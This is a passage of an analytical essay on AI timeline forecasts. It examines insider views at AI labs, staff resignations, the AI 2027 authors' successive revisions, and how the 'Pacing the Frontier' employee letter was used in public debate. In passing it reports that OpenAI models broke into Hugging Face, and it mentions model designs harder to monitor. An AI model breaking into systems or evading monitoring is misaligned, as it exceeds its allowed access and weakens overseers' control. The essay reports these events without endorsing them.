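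A weaker version could still be true. The median forecast among safety staff might be two years earlier than among capabilities staff, with a lot of overlap between the groups. Only a survey could detect that difference, and none of the studies by Field and colleagues, Anthropic or METR reports forecasts separately for the two groups. A lab may have better data that it hasn't published. To separate the two explanations, it would also need to ask staff for their forecasts when they join and every year after that, and record who changes teams.

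The closest thing to a comparison of staff groups is a remark by Marks, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was comparing senior and junior employees, not safety and capabilities staff, and he was describing their concern rather than their forecasts. If he's right, senior staff may be more worried because they see more, or because the people who joined Anthropic early were already the most worried and have had longer to become senior.

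Staff views may depend more on the employer than on the role. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" what is at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understand the risks but keep going because they don't trust a rival to be as careful. He did the same kind of work at both companies, so his comparison is less likely to reflect a difference between safety and capabilities teams. But this is one person's impression after only four months at Anthropic, and it is again about how dangerous the technology is, not when it will arrive.

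### What staff can't or won't say

Confidentiality probably restricts capabilities staff more than safety staff. A safety researcher can often explain a worry without revealing how to build a better model. But a pre-training researcher's best reason for forecasting an early date may be an unreleased result or a new technique, which a lab wants to hide from competitors. Coxon published his date without any such evidence. Gizmodo was baffled by the size of the reaction, since Coxon acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

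This may partly explain why people associate short timelines with safety staff. Even if both groups had identical forecasts, the public would hear more from the people who can explain theirs.

Better protection for whistleblowers would only partly fix this. In 2024, current and former lab employees asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement clauses, let staff report concerns anonymously, allow open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks after other channels fail. But AI News reports that their demand for open criticism let companies protect trade secrets. A company could therefore meet that demand and still prevent a researcher from explaining why she expects automated research in 2028.

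Money discourages people in both roles from speaking. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before their stock starts to vest, and Coxon left two months short of that. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticised more harshly, so speaking out was against his financial interest. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right about 2027.

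Executives may also tone down what they say. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Critics of the labs suspect instead that executives exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Both could be true of different people, or of the same person talking to an investor and then to a colleague.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October, tell the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals and the rumours about them have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI maintains that it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

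In the letter, all three deny leaking information to a news outlet about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and they say the article hurt their own work. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation into OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. According to the letter, he tried to follow the company's policies while it was still writing them. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, and the letter's account is that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang, according to the letter, had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes.

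Both sides could be partly right. If OpenAI was developing its rules during the investigation, the three may have followed the norms they knew and still shared something that the company now considers off limits. A colleague who reads both accounts can't tell exactly what staff may share, so the safest response is to say less to outsiders.

The letter contains no forecasts, and the three never suggest that OpenAI dismissed them over their timelines. But the dismissals could affect what other staff say in future. A safety researcher who thinks the risks are overblown can probably still say so without worrying about her job, but if the letter is right, a more alarmed colleague will hesitate to speak. OpenAI's safety staff could then appear calmer in public than they are.

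Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024, and that a "chilling effect" had discouraged people from publishing research on the risks of such AI. If those who left had expected it sooner than those who stayed, the team's average forecast would have moved later without anyone changing their mind. Resignations could therefore change the result of a comparison between safety and capabilities staff.

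### Departures as evidence

People usually quit for ordinary reasons, such as a better job or exhaustion, and their departures rarely make the news. Someone who quits because they think AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to tell the public. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are very alarmed, and a tenth of each group leaves in a year, so that 10 alarmed researchers and 90 others leave. If half of the alarmed leavers publish a warning and one of the other 90 publishes an essay arguing that the fears are exaggerated, the public will see five warnings and one reassurance, even though nine in ten of the lab's researchers aren't very alarmed.

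Some safety staff have in fact resigned. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit that autumn and argued in *The Atlantic* that labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These resignations may also have reinforced the belief that only safety staff are alarmed.

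Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is a more useful case for forecasting because he was not a safety researcher and he changed his timeline as well as his level of concern. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had previously thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner.

The public hears a few warnings far more often than the rest. Coxon's post got over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon benefited from timing, because Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, and that once a claim starts spreading, repetition makes it seem more plausible. This can happen whether or not the claim is true, so Coxon's larger audience isn't evidence of better forecasting than Sharma's.

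Counting resignations can also understate the alarm among a lab's staff, because many worried people stay. Hubinger thinks there is a more than one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, and he still works at Anthropic. Someone who expects automated research next year may have a particularly strong reason to stay, since quitting would give up any influence they have just before it matters most. If Coxon hadn't resigned, Hubinger might not have posted his estimate that week, and an outsider counting departures would have missed him.

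## How the AI 2027 authors moved their dates later and then earlier

Most of the lab staff who spoke out in September 2026 have published no more than one date, which is too few to show how they respond to new evidence. The *AI 2027* forecasters have published dates repeatedly and explained most of the changes. They moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. By November they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027.

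### One former lab employee among the authors

Journalists often introduce these forecasts by mentioning Daniel Kokotajlo's old job at OpenAI. In China, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026) reported the November forecast this way. But Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and none of their biographies there lists a job at a frontier lab. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast with the group in August 2026, was not an author of the scenario.

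Kokotajlo's inside knowledge was more than two years old by November 2026. The group relies mainly on METR's tests, Anthropic's surveys and its own modelling, most of which outsiders can also read. Its revisions are therefore better evidence of how careful forecasters change their minds than of what lab staff believe.

### April 2025

*AI 2027* depicts AI automating all coding around the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander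 suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast.

FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the timelines forecast published with the scenario, disagreed much more. It predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the others expected. (A superhuman coder is similar to an Automated Coder, or AC, but somewhat stronger.) The others' model gave medians of 2027 to 2028, a wait of roughly two to three years. Tripling that wait puts FutureSearch's forecast between 2031 and 2034. In October 2025 it defended the longer estimate by quoting Karpathy, who had just told Patel that the bottleneck for coding agents was "actually making it work".

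### How the December 2025 model works

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which starts from METR's time horizon. The forecaster guesses how long a task AI would have to complete before a lab had an automated coder (AC), then extends the trend until it reaches that length.

Suppose the best model can complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time, a starting point invented for this example. Until April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AC requires tasks that take a person three working years, or about 6,000 hours, and that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months. On those estimates, the horizon has to double about 12.5 times, so AC is 69 months away.

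The model then adjusts this trend. Progress could slow because labs may not be able to keep increasing their chips and staff at the current rate, or speed up because AI may accelerate the research. The authors also think each doubling should eventually take less time than the last. They reason that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a trend with constant doubling times never reaches.

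That last assumption has a large effect on the forecast. If each doubling in the example takes 10% less time than the one before, AC is about 40 months away instead of 69. A commenter tried removing the assumption from the new model, so that each doubling required the same amount of progress, and AC did not arrive until 2042. The commenter was writing to titotal, the pseudonymous author of a long critique of the 2025 model. titotal replied that the AI 2027 authors should test their models against real data, and that METR's simpler trend looked pretty good by comparison.

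The authors write that only some of the model's settings have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They argue that the model is still useful because it makes those guesses explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the result differs, as the commenter did.

After AC, the model estimates how long AI needs to match the best human researcher's taste, and then how fast AI can improve itself. Progress can keep accelerating if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Otherwise the acceleration fades until the lab gets more chips.

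### Why the dates moved later

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. With median settings, it gave 2032, which is within FutureSearch's range. According to AI Futures Project, the improved modelling changed the authors' views more than new evidence did. The main improvement was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding.

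This matters because any early speedup shortens the time left until AC. If the remaining research would take people six years without AI, and AI doubles their average pace, AC arrives in three years. If AI raises their average pace by only 20%, it arrives in five.

Lifland's version of the model gave late 2030 for AC, and he moved his own median to mid-2032. He expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found, and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. He gave a 10% chance of AC by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

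Kokotajlo was less comfortable with the result. His intuition was that "we just aren't more than 5 years away from the AC milestone", given how far AI had come in the previous five. He concluded that this intuition was probably wrong, so he gave it some weight but mostly went with the model. His median was late 2029.

### What newspapers reported in January 2026

The press noticed the new model a few weeks later. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said that the authors were "going back on their predictions" and that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence in 2034. It also said he had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. But in the scenario, superintelligence does not arrive until about the end of 2027, and one of the two endings is a slowdown.

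The 2034 date doesn't fit Kokotajlo's forecasts. His median for AC was late 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year later. Medians don't add up exactly, but these suggest superintelligence around the end of 2030. The 2034 figure is probably the new model's output at median settings. In its January clarification, AI Futures Project accused other newspapers of using that output.

The reporters' confusion is understandable. A single run of the model with every setting at its median can give a quite different date from the median of thousands of runs with varied settings. Both can differ from the date an author believes after allowing for the model's faults. In the same post, Lifland had published a model date in 2030 and a personal date in 2032 for the same milestone.

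The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, though they exaggerated the delay by several years in Kokotajlo's case. Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was 2031 in April 2025. He moved it to 2033 in July, after corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and to 2035 in November, after seeing early results from the new model. The authors started moving their dates earlier again three months after the January articles.

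### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the scenario predicted that AI's score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. They also estimated that AI was speeding up the labs' software research less than predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025.

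In the scenario, AC arrives 1.75 years after publication. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, AC will take 1.75 / 0.65, or about 2.7 years, and arrive at the end of 2027. If it continues at 75%, AC will take 2.3 years and arrive in the summer of 2027. In February the authors expected growth in chips and staff to slow down, and after adjusting for that they got mid-2028.

They later raised the grade, to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. Part of that increase came from new data, but part came from a change in what they counted. In August they dropped the old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been one of the worst misses. The grade also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over individual predictions already gave 75%, while averaging by category gave 58–66%. The move from 65% to 75% therefore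 doesn't by itself show that AI sped up.

The grading also revealed a mistake in the graph of time horizons that the authors shared in 2025, which didn't show a real run of their model. Actual horizons had grown at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a real run. The published graph therefore made the authors' coding forecast look far too aggressive, when their model's forecast was almost exactly right.

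The authors think the scenario's early-2026 chapter, on coding automation, was very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects under state direction, but the authors have seen no sign of that.

### April 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

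METR had published revised time-horizon measurements that showed a faster trend, and new models had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

In the earlier example, the horizon now has to double only 11 times, at 4 months each, so AC is 44 months away instead of 69. The shorter doubling time accounts for about 19 of the 25 months saved, and the lower requirement for the other 6. The full model includes other factors, so Kokotajlo's actual median moved by less than this. The shorter doubling time came from measurements, which is encouraging. The lower requirement is harder to evaluate, because nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have, and nobody can find out by being impressed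 by a model.

The authors also gave some weight to the views of lab researchers they respect, who kept saying in public and in private that automated AI R&D would arrive sooner than the authors expected. They didn't give these views much weight, because many other researchers have longer timelines.

### August 2026 and the uplift method

By August the authors had become unhappy with relying on time horizons alone. It wasn't clear that any finite horizon corresponded to AC, and people who disagreed about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last could get very different dates from the same data. So the authors added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers.

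The method tracks uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means AI isn't helping at all. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. If it kept doubling at that rate from Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x in August 2026, uplift would reach his threshold for AC in spring 2027. With the five-month doubling time he used, this simple version of the method gives May 2028.

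The two-month figure is shaky because it relies on two surveys that asked different people and summarised their answers differently. The 1.25x was a median among Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding agent, while the 4x was a geometric mean from the other survey. Kokotajlo argued, correctly, that overestimates by staff wouldn't matter much if staff overestimated by a similar amount each time, but these surveys can't establish that they did.

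A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raises a more basic problem. A lab would fire its programmers only if AI could work without them, and a large speedup doesn't show that it can. If people still have to do 5% of the original work, AI can make coding up to 20 times faster, but the lab would produce nothing after firing them all. The full model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, so it avoids this problem only if that assumption is right and the last few tasks don't take much longer than the others.

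The authors' other new method uses revenue. The leading lab's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index, so the authors extended that relationship and guessed what a lab's revenue would be when it reached AC. They expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had guessed the settings without calculating the results. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because he made all the guesses with the same overall impression of where AI was going. AI Futures Project admits that the authors could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his settings for it.

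The new medians, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland, were only somewhat earlier than April's. Kokotajlo gave AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070.

### November 2026

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues reported that they all now expected SAR in 2027, unless labs or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

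METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the move to earlier dates, because its estimates implied that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the AI 2027 authors' most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

It was also ahead of the original scenario. In *AI 2027*, the leading lab uses AI to make a week and a half of algorithmic progress every week, as 凤凰网 explains. Better algorithms are only part of overall progress, so the authors reproduced the scenario with their model to find when overall progress would reach 1.7x. That happened around April 2027, five months later than METR's figures imply.

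This comparison is odd because in the scenario AI has already automated coding by April 2027, whereas METR found that in October 2026 AI was still mostly helping people. Either partial automation speeds up research more than the authors assumed, or the 1.7x figure is too high.

The authors then used several methods to forecast SAR.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
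| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep accelerating progress without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

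In most of the runs the authors kept for the February date, AI already has good research taste and speeds up its own improvement from there. When they also required a 1.2x acceleration in May, SAR arrived later because growth between May and November was slower in the remaining runs.

The straight-line method is more persuasive because it has SAR arriving in 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent pace. But for this method too, the authors relied partly on the runs they had kept to decide which settings were plausible. Several of the other methods use Anthropic's data, so the six results are not independent.

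### Objections to the November forecast

Tadepalli doubts that AI's contribution was large enough to justify the new dates, because Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more chips for experiments. If it had twice as much computing power for experiments as its past trend implied, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. A much smaller labour uplift could then explain METR's estimate.

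He also thinks the uplift figures are implausible. If researchers worked seven times faster, the same kind of model would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up only 40% of the team to keep the best AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3x, which speeds up overall progress by only about 10%.

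This is a better question than asking people how productive they feel, because it makes them consider what they would give up. But it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3x, but not by much.

His other evidence is that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up with its rivals' public models. DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI-driven research were already decisive, a lab with weaker internal models should be falling further behind. Tadepalli acknowledges that Anthropic may have a large lead in unreleased models, so this is only weak evidence against the forecast.

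Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace. In April the AI 2027 authors had heard claims like these from lab researchers and given them little weight. That was reasonable at the time, because staff disagreed and outsiders couldn't check their claims, but it made the November jump bigger.

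### Good updating or an unstable model

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median, unless stated | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Moved from 2027 while writing the scenario |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | Expected mistakes in a model that gave December 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 | Mostly followed the new model |
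| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2032 | New model, plus allowance for its mistakes |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 | Faster time-horizon trend, Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 | Faster time-horizon trend |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | November 2027 | Uplift and revenue methods, grading of *AI 2027* |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue methods, faster growth in research taste |
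| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2029 | First forecast |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | SAR | In 2027, if nobody slows down | METR's report |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's report |

A good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions, because if she could tell in advance which way her next revision would go, she should already have made it. Moving later and then earlier is therefore not a sign of bad forecasting. Most of the AI 2027 authors' revisions were also small compared with their stated uncertainty. When Lifland moved his median by a year and a half in April, his range already covered several decades.

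The April 2026 revision looks like good updating because the authors acknowledged that AI's time horizons had grown faster than they expected and moved their dates by a moderate amount.

The December 2025 revision looks worse. The authors moved their dates years later mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would accelerate research before it automated all coding. METR's evidence now suggests that this change was at least partly a mistake. Eleven months later, AI appeared to be accelerating research more than even the original scenario had predicted for that date. Kokotajlo would have been closer to his current view if he had trusted his intuition over the new model.

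The size of the November jump is harder to judge. In August Lifland's median for AC was January 2030, and his published range suggests he gave it perhaps a one in five chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By November he thought SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive by the end of 2027. To justify this change, the new evidence had to be at least four times as likely in a world where SAR arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. An eleven-week investigation inside a leading lab could produce evidence that strong.

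It could not have persuaded someone who fully trusted the August model, however. Suppose the chance of a 1.7x acceleration was 4%, and METR's findings were five times as likely with an acceleration that large as with a smaller one. The findings would then raise that chance to only about 17%. To raise it to 50%, they would have to be 24 times as likely, but METR itself wouldn't have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3x. The authors therefore must have concluded that their model was wrong, not just that an unlikely run had come true, and they say so. They list possible explanations for the error but reach no strong conclusion about which is right.

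Titotal had asked for roughly this test against data, and the model failed it. To their credit, the authors reported the failure in the same post as the new forecast. But the February 2027 date comes from the same model with most of its runs removed, and the model may still contain whatever made it wrong in August. The straight-line forecast for the second half of 2027 is a better guide to what they believe, although it will also be wrong if AI's research taste is worse than they inferred.

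The dates therefore moved both because the authors updated well on new evidence and because their model was unstable. Anyone using these forecasts should check the reasons for each revision and give more weight to those that followed new measurements. This is possible because the authors explain their revisions, which most lab leaders who have given dates do not. The explanations will also make the authors' next revision informative, whether it moves the dates earlier or later. If Anthropic's pace falls back towards its old trend in early 2027, the authors should move their dates later again.

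## How insiders' timelines are used in public argument

In newspapers, lawsuits and legislatures, people rarely cite reasoning as detailed as that in *AI 2027*. More often they cite the fact that staff at AI companies are worried. They often point to a July 2026 open letter that over a thousand employees signed and that gives no date.

### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, because competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

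The letter's only statement about timing is that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". An employee who thinks her company is wrong could sign this, since it describes what the companies believe. "Could be" might mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance, and the letter doesn't define "close" or "automating AI research".

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* treats this looseness as a strength, because people could sign without believing that the time to act had come or endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, called the wording "softpedaling". He wanted the letter to mention an option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz would have liked that too, but thinks the letter would have lost many signatures by using the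 word "stop". If he is right, the looser wording attracted more signatures but made each one weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

### Who signed

By late July, the site listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison later reported 1,324. The most detailed breakdown comes from akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who saved a copy of the list on July 28, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, looked up the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn the same day.

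| Employer | Signatories | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not given | Unknown |
| Others | 18 | Not given | Unknown |

The Google share is probably too high, because the headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company. About 4% of staff across the first three companies had signed on the first day. Mowshowitz notes that a much larger share of the best-known people signed, and that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

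The signatories included Amodei, Clark and Pachocki, as well as Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic. Others were recruiters, account executives, a lawyer, a content producer and a network engineer, and hundreds gave no job title.

### What a signature shows

A signature shows that someone supports building tools for a slowdown, but not when they expect automated AI research or how likely they think it is. Suppose one signatory's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher is 2027, while another's is 2040, with a 10% chance by 2028. Both could reasonably sign, because an international agreement takes years to prepare and work has to start before it's clear whether one will be needed.

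The signatories' remarks confirm how widely they differ. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know "whether or when" a slowdown might be necessary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban" in the near future.

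Seventy people had added public comments by July 28, and a few mentioned dates. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies debate whether AI will advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, expected superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. These comments are more useful to a forecaster than the signatures, although they concern different milestones and Wolfe was describing other people's views.

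Even Mowshowitz, who reads the request correctly, infers too much from the signatures. He writes that they show "unmistakably" that many lab employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. Some of the comments fit that description. But if people could sign without holding any particular view of the risk, as he argues, the number of signatures doesn't measure how many are terrified. Some may have signed mainly in reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. David Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study with Field, guessed that many people signed out of a general unease with several causes.

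### From a request for tools to a demand for a slowdown

Several news organisations described the request as stronger than it was. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story published by ABC7 Los Angeles, opens with the claim that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, then describes the actual request in the next sentence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also has "slowdown" in its headline, while *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) presents the letter as a call for rules.

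Others were more careful. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* explains that the letter is "not a call to stop". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

The mistake is understandable, because some signatories do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Altman said in a podcast that week that the world might have to pace AI development. A reporter could accurately have written that some OpenAI researchers wanted a slowdown, but not that a thousand employees did. Congressman Ted Lieu also stretched the letter when, according to The Next Web, he linked it to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch",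 which the signatories hadn't mentioned.

### Earlier appeals to insiders

People had been citing insiders' expectations for years before the letter. On September 17, 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing subtitled "Insiders' Perspectives". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* describes them as former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but one of them, Helen Toner, had been on OpenAI's board, not its staff.

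One of the witnesses, William Saunders, had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years there. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he called it "plausible" that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, which would be September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Decoder's headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, left out "plausible". An opinion piece in TIME went further and used the hearing to argue that AGI was "an impending reality".

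In March 2025 the *New York Times* columnists Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose told their readers that people at AI labs expected AGI soon. Klein wrote that people from the labs and from government kept telling him so, but he named few of them, so his readers couldn't tell whether they trained models or wrote policy papers. *AI 2027*, published a few weeks later, named its insiders, opening with the fact that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The three have similar incentives, and *AI 2027*'s own forecasts relied on much better evidence than their predictions.

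### Warnings quoted against the companies

By November 2026, critics were citing insiders' warnings as a reason to stop the insiders' own companies. On November 12, four non-profits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a leader or a paper from each company. Altman said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs also write that the companies describe themselves as rapidly approaching the point where AI improves itself without people, and that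 the companies "are not wrong".

The quotations are good evidence that the companies' leaders knew about the risks, which may be what matters most in court, but poor evidence about timing. Musk's remark is from 2014 and Altman's is from 2015, before either man ran a company that trained large language models. The closest thing to a date comes from a Google DeepMind paper, which the plaintiffs cite as finding that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The plaintiffs kept the word "plausibly", which the *Fortune* headline in their footnote omits.

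Six days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) used the same approach against a single lab. The institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, cited Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk and the passage on Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration in the company's prospectus. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to investors that it was a "competitive advantage".

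These statements don't contradict each other, because a technology can be both dangerous and profitable. Tegmark also says Anthropic boasts "in private". The prospectus is public, though the institute does cite a leaked investor presentation from 2023. The institute claims that Anthropic's pursuit of self-improvement has nearly doubled the pace of AI development, but METR's estimate was for Anthropic's own models on well-specified tasks, and METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI.

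Insiders' warnings also came up in the election campaign. In his November victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked tech leaders who build bunkers while warning that their AI could cause human extinction, Nextgov/FCW reported.

Some people have responded to METR's report by asking for evidence instead of more testimony. In the US, some commentators want Congress to subpoena the material that Anthropic redacted. In the UK, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and technology committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. The company refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, defended the redactions much as McCandlish had, saying the details could help competitors. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Although this is a request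 rather than a subpoena, it is sensible, because Anthropic can show the evidence to a committee in confidence without showing it to competitors.

### The argument from insider testimony

Most of these appeals rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Insiders see evidence that other people don't.
2. They judge that evidence well.
3. They report their conclusions honestly.
4. They agree that AI will soon automate AI research.

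Some writers argue that insiders have access to the labs' work, report their views honestly, and expect automated AI researchers soon, so other people should expect them soon too. Each premise is true of some insiders, but writers often combine one person's access with another's honesty and a third's forecast.

The first premise has the most support. Lab employees who asked for better whistleblower protection in 2024 wrote, in a letter Saunders attached to his testimony, that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and only weak obligations to share it. Joseph's comment on the 2026 letter is a good example of what insiders can add. He wrote that every month Anthropic's models do more of the work of training new models, including designing and analysing experiments. Outsiders would struggle to observe that, and so might Anthropic employees outside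 research, such as account executives.

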